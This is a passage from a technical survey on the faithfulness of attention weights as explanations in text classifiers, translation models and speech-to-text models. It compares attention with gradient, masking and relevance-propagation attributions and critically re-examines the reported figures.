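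In their conference slides, Wiegreffe and Pinter listed three conditions for a faithful explanation: it is necessary, it is hard to manipulate, and it works out of context. But weights can fail the third condition and still be faithful. If a model attends to "and" because its state at that word contains information about "brilliant", the weights will be useless to a network that sees only the word "and". Conversely, weights that help the small network don't necessarily show what determined the LSTM's output.

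### Erasing states until the label changes

Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, whatever words those states contain. Their classifiers chose among five or ten labels for online reviews and questions. To erase a state, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others so they summed to 1 again, because a smaller sum could produce an input unlike any the model had seen in training.

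Erasing the state with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. But even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In recurrent models that attend to a text's sentences (usually ten or fewer), neither erasure changed the label in 84% to 90% of texts. A text can contain several sentences that each support the same label, so this does not show that the sentence with the highest weight had no influence.

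They therefore erased states in order of weight, highest first, and counted how many they had to erase before the label changed. They compared this order with a random one and with the order given by the gradient of the winning label's probability with respect to each weight. The gradient estimates how much the probability would rise if a weight grew slightly. Unlike the weight itself, it depends on the label, so it avoids the problem that Ding and colleagues found when the same weights are used to explain rival words.

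Attention order often did better than random order, but often much worse than gradient order. In ten of the 16 models whose encoder mixes words or sentences, gradient order changed the label sooner than attention order in more than half the texts. In all 16, gradient order was faster in at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention order was. Serrano and Smith used the gradient only to find a shorter list of states that changed the label, not as the true order of importance. Such a list shows that the states with the highest weights were not the smallest set the decision depended on.

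The encoder again made a large difference. Recurrent models that attend directly to words often kept the same label until most of the states had been removed. With encoders that mix each word only with its near neighbours, labels changed much sooner. With encoders that do no mixing, labels changed even sooner, and attention ranked the states about as well as the gradient did, or better.

Erasing states in this way favours those that support the winning label. A state that counts against that label may strongly influence the output, but erasing it makes the label more secure. Serrano and Smith acknowledged that attention might do better under a definition of importance that includes influence towards any label.

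### The only explanation, a faithful one or a plausible one

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted weights that show why the model made its prediction, and they required that very different weights should not lead to the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that this requirement makes sense for a faithful explanation, but argued that alternative weights do not count against an explanation that only has to be plausible. They argued that the right test of plausibility is to ask people, which neither pair did.

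A faithful explanation does not have to be the only one either. Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains "brilliant" or "moving", and a review contains both. Saying that the model relied on "brilliant" is true but incomplete. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that some users may be satisfied with an explanation that gives sufficient reasons but not all of them. Whether an explanation is the only one matters for the stronger claim that the model would have decided differently without the highlighted word. People often draw that conclusion from heatmaps, but the experiments give little support for it.

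The two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Each thanked the other in print, and Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace later wrote *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) together. Jain and Wallace had already pointed to models that select a few words and base the prediction only on those, which makes the selected words responsible for the output by design.

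Wiegreffe and Pinter also described attention as partly transparent, since the weights show how the model combined its hidden states. This is a much narrower claim than that the weights show which words mattered. Recent work on large language models still makes this distinction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examined what happens when a prompt forbids a word, calls attention weights a routing signal and not a direct indicator of information use. In the setting where most failures occurred, the average weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it did not.

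### Tying hidden states to their words

If mixed hidden states are the problem, changing the training might reduce the mixing. Tutek and Šnajder reasoned that training does not push a classifier to preserve information about each word, because the loss depends only on the final label. They tried several remedies. One, called tying, penalises the squared distance between each hidden state and the vector of its own word. Another hides some of the words and trains the model to predict them from the rest of the text, as in BERT's training.

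The table shows how many F1 points the models lost when the researchers shuffled the attention weights after training. The last two columns give the models' average confidence in the correct label when a single position has all the weight. A confidence of 0.5 means the model is undecided.

| Task | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, tying | Loss, hidden words | Confidence, ordinary training | Confidence, tying |
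|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 5.0 | 18.0 | 15.6 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Whole film reviews | 13.4 | 43.3 | 26.5 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 14.1 | 43.2 | 66.0 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| World or business news | 3.9 | 14.6 | 6.6 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Type of anaemia | 22.4 | 27.6 | 37.7 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The confidence figures explain much of the original result. After ordinary training on news articles, a single position gave the correct label an average probability of 0.89, so it made little difference where the model attended. With tying, predictions from the states of neutral words stayed closer to undecided, and the choice of position began to matter. Tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points when the attention weights were unchanged.

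The remedies varied in reliability. When dot-product attention replaced the small scoring network used for the table, the hidden-word method made models slightly less sensitive to shuffling on both film-review tasks. In preliminary tests, adding LSTM layers made ordinary models even less sensitive. For whole film reviews, the loss from shuffling fell from 13.4 points with one layer to 1.4 with three.

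Sensitivity to attention weights rules out many alternative heatmaps, but it does not show that the remaining one highlights the right words, so a more sensitive model does not necessarily have faithful weights. Tutek and Šnajder also defined faithful weights as those that fall mostly on words a human reader would consider relevant. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that describes a plausible explanation. If a model relied on an irrelevant word and attended to it, its weights would be faithful but would not meet Tutek and Šnajder's definition.

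### One label and many words

These experiments show that in recurrent models that classify a single text, a high weight on a position is weak evidence that the prediction depended on the word there. The evidence is stronger when a few words decide the label, as in the diabetes records, or when the encoder mixes less information between words. Jain and Wallace left models that produce sequences for future work, and said that people less often want to explain translations than classifications.

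The more outputs a model can choose from, the less its attention weights can vary without changing the output probabilities. With $T$ positions and $K$ labels, new weights must meet $K-1$ conditions to keep every probability the same, and they must also sum to 1, so they can vary in at most about $T-K$ dimensions. For a translation model that chooses among 30,000 words for a 15-word sentence, there are far more conditions than weights. If its context vectors have 128 entries and no source state is a mixture of the others, only the original weights will give exactly the same probabilities. Consistent with this, Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that shuffling had a much larger effect on the CNN questions, the most open-ended of the tasks.

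Keeping the same top word is much easier than keeping every probability, and in the "green field" example even equal weights kept the top word. Serrano and Smith had a different concern about translation, that almost any change to the weights might replace the top word, so counting replacements would be a poor measure of importance.

Unlike these classifiers, a decoder can also use the words it has already produced, so some steps may depend less on attention. At other steps, one changed word becomes the next input and can alter the rest of the sentence. Chaszczewicz reports that Vashishth and colleagues think attention acts only as a gate when a model classifies a single text, and is more informative in other tasks.

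## Changing the attention weights of translation models

The attention weights of a simple text classifier depend only on the text, while those of a translation model also depend on the decoder's current state. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued that this difference explains why classifiers often keep their predictions when researchers change their attention weights. They expected a translation model's weights to be a better guide to its reasoning.

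### Attention as a gate

Gates, like those in GRUs and LSTMs, control how much of a vector passes on. In the gated networks that Vashishth and colleagues use for comparison, both the gate and the vector come from the same input $X$:

$$f(X)\odot\sigma(g(X))$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In the classifiers, the attention score of a hidden state $h_t$ is $c\cdot\tanh(Wh_t+b)$, where $W$, $b$ and $c$ are the same for every text after training. The formula multiplies each state by its attention weight if $g$ is this score, $f$ is the identity and $\sigma$ is replaced by a softmax. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that such weights are only gates and do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

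They say the reduction fails when the score also depends on a second text or a decoder state. In a classifier, a given hidden state for "brilliant" always gets the same score. A model translating "the green field" into French has to give the state at "green" a low score when it produces "champ" and a high score when it produces "vert".

The comparison is loose even for classifiers, because gates open independently while softmax weights compete.

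### Altered weights in three kinds of task

Vashishth and colleagues tested the argument by replacing the learned weights with equal, random or shuffled ones. They used the equal and random weights either in both training and testing or only in testing. The table gives the change in accuracy for the first six tasks and in BLEU for the last two.

| Task | Original score | Equal weights, training and testing | Equal weights, testing only | Shuffled weights, testing only |
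|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Whole film reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| World or business news | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp ratings | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| English-German image descriptions | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
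| English-German news commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Keeping attention weights equal throughout training and testing lowered scores on two-text tasks by 49.5% on average, and on translation by 51.2%. For single-text tasks, Vashishth and colleagues report a loss of 0.1%, but their own results show an average loss of about half a percentage point. Both figures are far smaller than the losses on two-text tasks and translation.

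Part of the contrast comes from how the models are built. In the task with two sentences, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's states, and the second sentence affects that sum only through the attention weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes all information about the second sentence, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about the level of guessing among three labels. This shows that the model cannot work without its attention weights, but disabling any component that carried the second sentence would have the same effect.

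A translation model depends less on the context vector, because its decoder also uses its own state and its earlier output. If the attention weights are kept equal during training, the context vector is the same for every output word, much as in models without attention. A model trained this way still reached 20.9 BLEU on short image descriptions, but only 3.9 on news commentary.

When the weights were made equal in testing but not in training, BLEU fell to 1.9 and 0.8. Any single word depends on its weights less than these scores suggest, because errors accumulate through the sentence.

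Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. They usually were with the original weights, both for film reviews and for questions about short invented stories. Shuffling the weights lowered accuracy from 91% to 84% on the reviews, but from 98% to 24% on the questions. One review called a film great but said it was "too bad" that it was not available on home video. The largest weights fell on "great", "too" and "bad", which include evidence for both labels. This fits the idea of a gate that lets opinions through whether they are positive or negative.

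### Whether a gate can explain anything

An attention weight that acts as a gate can still give useful information about a prediction. If the weight on a state is close to zero, almost nothing of that state enters the context vector. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. It suggests that removing an image region with a large cross-attention weight should tend to change the output more, because the weight gates how much of the region enters the text's representation. The paper offers this as an intuition, not a proof, for why attention can help predict the effect of removing a region, and it treats attention as only one of the paths through the network.

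At any single output step, cross-attention can also be described as a gate. The decoder state is fixed, so the scores depend only on the source states, as in a classifier. At the next step, the new decoder state changes which gates open, but the multiplication works the same way. If being a gate ruled out an explanation, it would also rule one out in translation.

Whether attention weights explain a prediction depends largely on what they weight. Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that a model can give a faithful explanation if it selects a few words and predicts only from those. But in translation models, as in classifiers, attention usually weights hidden states that each mix information from several words.

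A large loss in BLEU after changing the attention weights does not show that the original weights were on the right words. Koehn and Knowles's German-English model translated well, although its whole heatmap was off by one position. Shuffling its weights would presumably have ruined the translation, but a reader of the original heatmap would have linked most words to the wrong source word.

### One output word at a time

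In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) let a trained model translate each sentence normally, then changed the attention weights for one output word at a time and checked whether the model still chose that word. They left the earlier output and all later steps unchanged, so errors did not accumulate.

The model had a bidirectional LSTM encoder and an LSTM decoder, each with two layers, and a single set of attention weights per output word. Moradi and colleagues trained and tested it on the German-English part of IWSLT 2014, a standard collection of translated talks. Its translations of the test set contained 139,465 tokens, of which 68% were function words such as "the" and "is", punctuation marks or end-of-sentence tokens. The other 32% were content words.

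In one German sentence, the model translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" with most of its attention on "verfügbar". When the researchers removed all the weight from "verfügbar" and gave the largest weight to "alle" ("everyone"), the model still produced "accessible". They call such weights counterfactual. They argue that if weights favouring a different source word lead to the same output, the original weights cannot justify that output. But "alle" comes directly before "verfügbar" in the sentence, so its encoder state may also contain information about that word.

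The table gives the share of words that stayed the same under each change.

| Change to the weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them so that a different state has the largest weight | 33% | 6% |
| Make them all equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest and scale up the rest | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three changes above keeps the word | 68% | 21% |
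| Set them all to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Put all the weight on the encoder's last state | 20% | 2% |
| Put all the weight on the state that had the most | 71% | 83% |
| Keep the largest and make the others equal | 86% | 86% |

Only the first three changes count as counterfactual. Equal weights are the weakest of the three because they favour no word instead of favouring a different one. Moradi and colleagues suggest that shuffling keeps the fewest words because it often puts a large weight on an arbitrary state, which adds misleading information to the context vector. They used the last four changes to find out how sensitive the model is.

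According to Bastings and Filippova, Grimsley and colleagues argue that tests like these cannot provide a causal explanation, because that would require changing attention while holding every other variable fixed, which deep networks do not allow. Testing one word at a time comes fairly close, since the source states, the decoder state and the earlier output stay fixed, and only the context vector and the quantities computed from it change. However, the new context vector may be unlike any the decoder was trained on.

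### Function words and content words

Across both groups, about 53% of output tokens stayed the same under at least one counterfactual (0.68 × 68% + 0.32 × 21%). Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention weights alone cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions. They add that the true figures must be higher, because they tried only three kinds of counterfactual.

For content words, though, the same results largely support attention. All three counterfactuals changed 79% of them. In the last rows of the table, using only the state with the largest weight kept 83% of the content words, while removing that state changed 85%. For at least two thirds of the content words, therefore, the model produced the word from the top state alone and did not produce it without that state. The corresponding minimum for function words is only 19%.

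However, this is evidence about hidden states, not single words. The count also doesn't measure probabilities. A word that remains the most likely choice may have become much less likely than before, so some of the words that did not change may still have depended partly on the original weights.

Models also seem to use the source differently when they produce function words. When Moradi and colleagues kept the largest weight but spread the rest equally over the other source states, 86% of function words stayed the same, compared with 71% when the state with the largest weight received all the weight. For content words, the difference was only three percentage points. Information from the rest of the sentence apparently helps the model produce function words, though it matters little how the model distributes weight over that part.

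Moradi and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that the decoder relies more on the translation so far for function words and more on the source for content words. Their lists of individual words suggest that a word's survival depends on how easily the decoder can predict it. The content words that survived most often include "bit" (88%), "course" (87%) and "states" (73%), which commonly complete "a little bit", "of course" and "united states". The content words "just" and "really" survived only 29% and 37% of the time. Among function words, the second half of contractions such as "don't" survived 96% of the time, but "this" only 42%.

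### Commas and sentence endings

When all the attention weights are set to zero, the decoder receives no context vector from the source, but it still has its own state and its earlier output. The model kept 9% of its function words, and all of them were commas. Moradi and colleagues infer that the decoder predicts commas very well without attention.

The counts could also come from a broken decoder. The model had produced 8,582 commas, about 9% of its function words, so nearly all the commas must have stayed the same. A decoder that produced a comma at every step, regardless of the sentence, would give the same result. Counting only the unchanged words therefore cannot distinguish skilful prediction from repetition of a single token.

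The end-of-sentence token remained unchanged under at least one counterfactual in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues attribute this to decoder units, described in earlier research, that track the translation's length. In their view, the model ends the sentence on a signal from these units rather than on information from attention. But when all the weights were zero, only commas remained unchanged, so the model needed some input from attention to end the sentence. It hardly mattered which states supplied that input, since giving all the weight to the encoder's last state kept 99% of the sentence endings.

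Translation models sometimes stop too early and leave part of the source untranslated. Moradi and colleagues advise against using the attention weights shown in heatmaps to find out why. Their results support that advice even if the account of length-tracking units is incomplete.

### Training a model to depend on its weights

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, scored faithfulness as the share of output tokens that change under all three counterfactual alterations of the attention weights. Higher scores are better, the reverse of the 2019 table. The researchers also repeated the shuffling several times to look for a change in the output.

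They then trained models to score higher. After ordinary training, they continued with an extra term in the loss:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \log p(\hat y\mid x,\alpha^{(i)})$$

Here $\hat y$ is the word the model originally chose, $x$ is the source sentence and $\alpha^{(i)}$ is one of the three altered sets of weights. Training lowers this term by making the original word less likely under the altered weights. The extra term did not work when used from the start of training, because a model first has to learn to give correct translations a reasonable probability.

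| Direction | Content words, before | Content words, after | Function words, before | Function words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 76% | 89% | 32% | 86% |
| Czech to English | 78% | 89% | 33% | 82% |

Translation quality was slightly higher with the new term. Averaged over three models, BLEU was 25.2 for German and 20.4 for Czech, compared with 24.9 and 19.7 for models that had the same amount of extra training without the term. The researchers suggest that the term stops the decoder from relying too much on its own earlier output. In one example, the ordinary model added "america" after "hundreds of miles away from north", although the word is not in the German sentence. The new model did not add it.

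The dependence on attention also extended to alterations not used in training. A Czech-English model trained only against shuffled weights changed 97% of its function words when the weights were made equal, up from 48%.

Training a model to concentrate its attention did not have the same effect. When Moradi and colleagues did this with another German-English model, the entropy of its attention weights (0 when one position has all the weight, 1 when all are equal) fell from 0.29 to 0.14, but its scores stayed at 76% and 33%. In the model trained to depend on its weights, the entropy rose slightly, to 0.32. A heatmap with a few bright squares is therefore no evidence that a model depends more on its attention weights.

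As with Tutek and Šnajder's remedies, making a model more sensitive to its attention weights does not make the weights faithful. A model could pass the test by learning to output a different word whenever the weights are unusual. The training also changes the model's behaviour rather than explaining it better. The extra term discourages the decoder from predicting a word mainly from its own earlier output, as when it predicts "gentlemen" after "ladies and". Moradi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unwanted for function words, and note that the term could exclude them.

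Bastings and Filippova report that Pruthi and colleagues trained models whose attention weights misrepresented which words the models relied on.

### Cross-attention in Transformers

Moradi and colleagues excluded Transformers because their attention heads may differ in faithfulness. They expected larger models to score worse, since a stronger decoder can predict more words without the source.

In 2019, Vashishth and colleagues tested a Transformer by shuffling the weights of one layer at a time in the encoder's self-attention, the decoder's self-attention or the cross-attention. Translation quality fell most when they shuffled the cross-attention and the first part of the decoder. In BERT, shuffling had a large effect even when the model classified a single text, because self-attention computes each token's weights with respect to another token. The gate argument therefore does not cover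 Transformer classifiers. But shuffling self-attention also changes the hidden states, whereas the tests on recurrent classifiers changed only how the model combined states that had already been computed.

Some recent studies still interpret Transformer heatmaps without altering any weights. For instance, *Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models and Transformer-Based Machine Translation for English-Tamil* reports that cross-attention in the last decoder layer shows clear diagonals for clean data and blurred patterns for noisy data. A blurred pattern could mean that the model locates the right words less accurately, or that it relies on them less. Altering the weights would help distinguish between these explanations.

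Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, replaced Transformer cross-attention in both training and testing. For each sentence pair, they used a trained translation model, the teacher, to map how important each source token was for each target token. They then trained a new model of the same design, the student, to translate with these maps in place of its own cross-attention scores. The table gives BLEU for three kinds of map. Value zeroing measures how much a token's representation changes when another token's value vector is set to zero.

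| Cross-attention scores | German to English | French to English | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Teacher's attention weights | 15.7 | 16.6 | 13.7 |
| Teacher's value zeroing | 21.0 | 24.5 | 39.1 |
| Teacher's saliency | 24.2 | 25.5 | 40.0 |

The teacher's attention weights did worst in all three languages, but the student received only a transformed version of them. Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged the weights over all heads and layers, rescaled each target token's values to run from 0 to 1, and then applied a softmax. After that, the largest weight can be at most 2.7 times the smallest, so in a sentence of 20 tokens, no token can have more than about 13% of the weight. The student therefore received nearly equal weights, however sharp the teacher's attention had been.

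The researchers suspect a different problem. They computed the maps for a fixed translation, but in testing the student generated its own translation. Once that differed from the fixed one, the map for, say, the tenth word no longer matched the tenth word the student produced. Both problems affect all three kinds of map, so neither fully explains why attention did worst.

The maps were informative. When they replaced the scores in the encoder's self-attention, German-English BLEU rose to 40.2. This was possible because the maps came from the reference translation and so gave the student information about the answer. The Arabic results are also erratic. Saliency and a closely related gradient method scored almost the same as each other for German and French, but 40.0 and 14.3 respectively for Arabic.

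The student learned with the replaced weights, so this experiment is closer to Wiegreffe and Pinter's transfer of attention weights to a simpler network than to the one-word test of 2019. It measures whether one model's weights are useful to another. To test whether a trained Transformer depends on its own cross-attention, one would have to change that model's weights for one output word at a time, both in individual heads and in all heads together.

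## Attention compared with the measured influence of inputs

Researchers can also compare a model's unaltered attention weights with a separate measure of how much each input affects the output. Jain and Wallace made this comparison for text classifiers and found weak agreement in recurrent models. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) found closer agreement in models that transcribe and translate speech. Both results depend on the accuracy of the separate measure, and all such measures have known faults.

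### Gradients, masking and relevance propagation

Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each word's vector. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from saliency, which is how much the word contributed to the output. Suppose a model's output is $5x_1+x_2$, and the inputs are $x_1=0$ and $x_2=2$. The output is five times as sensitive to the first input as to the second, but the second contributes all of its value. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the right contributions, 0 and 2.

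Multiplying the gradient by the input fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals $x$ up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. At $x=3$ the gradient is zero, so the product is also zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as zero, to the actual input. With a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is one third, and multiplying it by the change in input, 3, gives the correct contribution of 1. But the result depends on the baseline, and it is not obvious which vector represents the absence of a word.

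Masking removes an input, or sets it to zero, and records the change in the output. It can miss redundant evidence. If either "brilliant" or "moving" is enough to make a review positive, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. Bastings and Filippova also warn that, as with altered attention weights, the output may change only because the model never saw such inputs in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that an explanation predict the effects of a set of interventions and that training have prepared the model for them. A translation model trained only on complete sentences would not meet the second condition for masking.

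Relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards. At each layer it divides every neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, so that the total stays the same. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used the rule

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}+\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right),\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

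where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ and $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ adds to it. The plus and minus signs separate positive from negative contributions, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their totals.

The choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can greatly change how relevance is divided among neurons. If three neurons contribute 3, 1 and −2, setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives them 75%, 25% and 0% of the relevance. Setting both to ½ gives them 37.5%, 12.5% and 50%. Voita and colleagues chose the first setting because the second produced heatmaps without reasonable patterns, so their idea of a plausible heatmap influenced a measure that is supposed to be faithful.

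### The case for saliency, and a reply

Despite these faults, Bastings and Filippova argue that saliency methods suit the usual purpose of explanation better than attention does. In most papers that use attention as an explanation, the goal is to find which input words mattered most for a prediction, and the intended reader is usually a model developer, who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods generally cover the whole computation, from the input word vectors to a particular output. An attention weight describes only one step, and by then each word's hidden state may already contain information about other words.

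Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients instead. They consider convenience a weak defence of attention, because computing gradients takes one line of code and one backward pass. They do not object to studying what attention does inside a model. They accept that attention may help other users, and cite an experiment in which supervised attention helped people finish a task faster.

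The best reply is that simple saliency methods are sometimes worse than attention. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of explaining classifiers and models that answer questions about images, using five measures of faithfulness. Multiplying the gradient by the input did better than raw attention on all five measures in simpler models, mostly LSTMs and convolutional networks, but worse on all five in Transformers.

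One measure is the average fall in the model's confidence when researchers remove the 5% to 50% of inputs that an explanation ranks highest. In the simpler models, the fall was 0.31 for the gradient method and 0.25 for attention. In the Transformers, it was 0.09 for the gradient method and 0.14 for attention. Replacing attention with a gradient method therefore does not necessarily give a more faithful explanation. Both Transformers answered questions about images, so the result may not hold for translation.

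The argument about convenience also applies only to the methods that need less computation. Masking one word at a time takes one run of the model per word, but methods that mask many random combinations of inputs can take thousands of runs.

### Cross-attention in speech models

Papi and colleagues used one of these compute-intensive masking methods. Developers already use cross-attention to estimate when each word was spoken and to decide when a live translation system has received enough audio to continue. In both cases, they assume that the weights show which audio the model relied on.

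The smallest of the three models, called base, has 125 million parameters and was trained on about 3,000 hours of speech. It transcribes English. The other two have 474 million and 878 million parameters and were trained on more than 150,000 hours. They transcribe English and Italian and translate between the two. All three models have a Transformer decoder and a Conformer encoder, which adds convolutions to the Transformer's self-attention. The test data were about three hours of English and six hours of Italian speech from the European Parliament.

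The audio enters the model as a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy at each time and frequency. The masking method, SPES, groups similar points into patches and sets each patch to zero with a probability of one half. It does this 20,000 times and records how much the probabilities for each output token change. Patches whose removal tends to cause large changes get high saliency.

An attention weight covers a 40-millisecond step and has no frequency dimension, so Papi and colleagues reduced the saliency map to the highest value within each step. They then calculated Pearson's correlation between these values and the attention weights, which is 1 if the paired values lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. The table shows the results for the base model.

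| Decoder layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.096 | 0.171 | 0.455 | 0.512 | 0.521 | 0.517 |
| Average of all eight heads | 0.111 | 0.178 | 0.443 | 0.546 | 0.578 | 0.588 |

Later layers agree better with saliency, and the average of a layer's heads usually agrees better than its best head does. A developer who reads timestamps from a single head may therefore discard useful information. Averaging the weights over every head and layer gives an agreement of 0.577, close to that of the best layer.

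The next table gives the correlations for weights averaged over all heads and layers. The last column compares attention with the saliency of the encoder's states rather than that of the audio.

| Model | Task | Audio | Encoder states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | English transcription | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| 474M | English transcription | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| 878M | English transcription | 0.621 | 0.718 |
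| 474M | Italian transcription | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| 878M | Italian transcription | 0.544 | 0.573 |
| 474M | English to Italian | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| 878M | English to Italian | 0.551 | 0.683 |
| 474M | Italian to English | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| 878M | Italian to English | 0.492 | 0.633 |

For each source language, agreement with the audio is lower for translation than for transcription. Papi and colleagues expected this, because translation is the harder task. Agreement is also higher for English speech than for Italian, which made up only 16% of the training data.

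The largest model's two figures for Italian speech in the last column may be swapped. Its best single layer reached 0.619 for transcription and 0.553 for translation, and in the other rows the average is close to the best layer's figure. Switching the two figures would not change the overall range.

### A correlation is not a share of relevance

Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention accounts for 49% to 63% of the input's relevance, and in their title they call it half an explanation. These percentages are the correlations for the two larger models, and a correlation must be squared to give the share of the variance in one set of numbers that a straight line can predict from the other. Squaring 0.49 to 0.63 gives only 24% to 40%. For the encoder states, correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 give 27% to 57%.

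Even the squared correlation does not measure a share of relevance. If attention rose with the square of saliency, the two would rank every moment of the audio in the same order, but their correlation would still be below 1. Papi and colleagues avoided comparing ranks because the order of the many irrelevant moments is arbitrary.

The correlation could also overstate how well attention explains the model's output. A model transcribes words in the order they are spoken, so attention and saliency both move forward through the audio. The output of a program given only the time at which each word was spoken would probably correlate with saliency too, although it would contain no information about the model. Comparing attention with that output would show how much of the correlation is specific to the model.

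A deletion test checks more directly whether the highlighted audio matters to the output. Papi and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked audio with zeros, 5% at a time, and measured how quickly the base model's transcription errors increased. A higher score means that the model relied more on the highly ranked audio. Attention scored 41.2, and saliency at the same resolution scored 52.9. The full saliency map, which also specifies frequencies, scored 91.3.

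About three quarters of the gap between 41.2 and 91.3 therefore comes from detail that attention weights cannot represent, because each time step has only one weight. The weights can show when an important sound occurred, but not which of its frequencies mattered. Saliency was usually concentrated in narrow frequency bands below 2,000 hertz, where many speech resonances lie.

The deletion test also favours SPES, because SPES finds important audio by setting it to zero and the test deletes audio in the same way. A random ranking would be a useful baseline, since deleting enough audio in any order will cause errors.

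The difference in computing time is much larger. On one graphics processor, producing the outputs and attention weights took 2.5 to 6.5 minutes, depending on the model and language. Producing the saliency maps took about 27 hours for the smallest model and six to eight days for the largest.

### Context mixing

Attention and audio saliency may differ partly because of context mixing, the spread of information between positions inside the encoder. As with "twice" in Aitken and colleagues' recurrent model, the decoder may attend to a state because it contains information about an earlier sound. The saliency map will then highlight the earlier sound, while attention highlights the later time of that state.

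To test this, Papi and colleagues applied masking after the encoder. They set each encoder state to zero with a probability of 0.7, repeated this 20,000 times, as before, and measured the effect on the output. Cross-attention works directly on these states, so mixing inside the encoder cannot cause a mismatch. The correlation rose by 0.03 to 0.18 in every row of the table.

Context mixing may not explain the whole rise. Encoder states have no frequency dimension, so this comparison did not require reducing a detailed map to one value per time step. The method of reduction affects the correlation with the audio, which fell from 0.572 to 0.459 on development data when the average replaced the highest value.

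The correlations with encoder states are still well below 1. One possible reason is that a state with a large weight can have a short value vector and add little, as Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT. Another is that the decoder can also carry information between steps through self-attention. If it took in the sound of "states" while producing "united", self-attention could pass that information to the next step, where the cross-attention weights would not show it. The measured influence is also an imperfect reference, since a decoder that receives only about three states in ten may behave unusually.

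These figures apply only to models with cross-attention. When developers connect speech to a large language model, they usually put the encoded audio before the text, and self-attention links the two. Lam, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Prepending or Cross-Attention for Speech-to-Text?*, trained both designs from scratch and found no clear advantage for the newer prepending design. Papi and colleagues did not test prepending, and its attention weights could agree with saliency more or less closely than cross-attention weights do.

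### Source and target contributions

Cross-attention weights always sum to 1 over the source, so they cannot show how much the decoder relied on the source compared with its own earlier output. Relevance propagation can measure this. *Neural Machine Translation* quotes Yanzhuo Ding and colleagues, who used the method for translation in 2017, as saying that attention alone is "not sufficient for deep interpretation".

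Voita and colleagues started from the number the model gives to its most likely next word and traced it back through the decoder. At each decoder layer, some relevance passes to the encoder through cross-attention. The rest eventually reaches the earlier target words. Because the total stays the same, the two contributions at output step $t$ satisfy

$$R_t(\text{source})+R_t(\text{target})=1$$

They applied this to English-French Transformers and averaged the results over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation grew longer, and it dropped sharply for the end-of-sentence token. The sharp drop fits Moradi and colleagues' finding that their model usually still ended its sentence after they altered its attention weights.

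When Voita and colleagues replaced the translation so far with an unrelated sentence, the source's share of the influence fell at every position. Even a single random word caused a large drop. They connect this to hallucinations, fluent translations that are largely unrelated to the source.

They also changed the training in ways that should affect the source's share. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones makes the preceding target words less reliable, so the model should learn to use the source more, and the source's measured share did rise. Replacing source words rather than target words lowered that share when the model received unrelated sentences. These results support the method, although they test only the overall balance between source and target, not the relevance of individual words.

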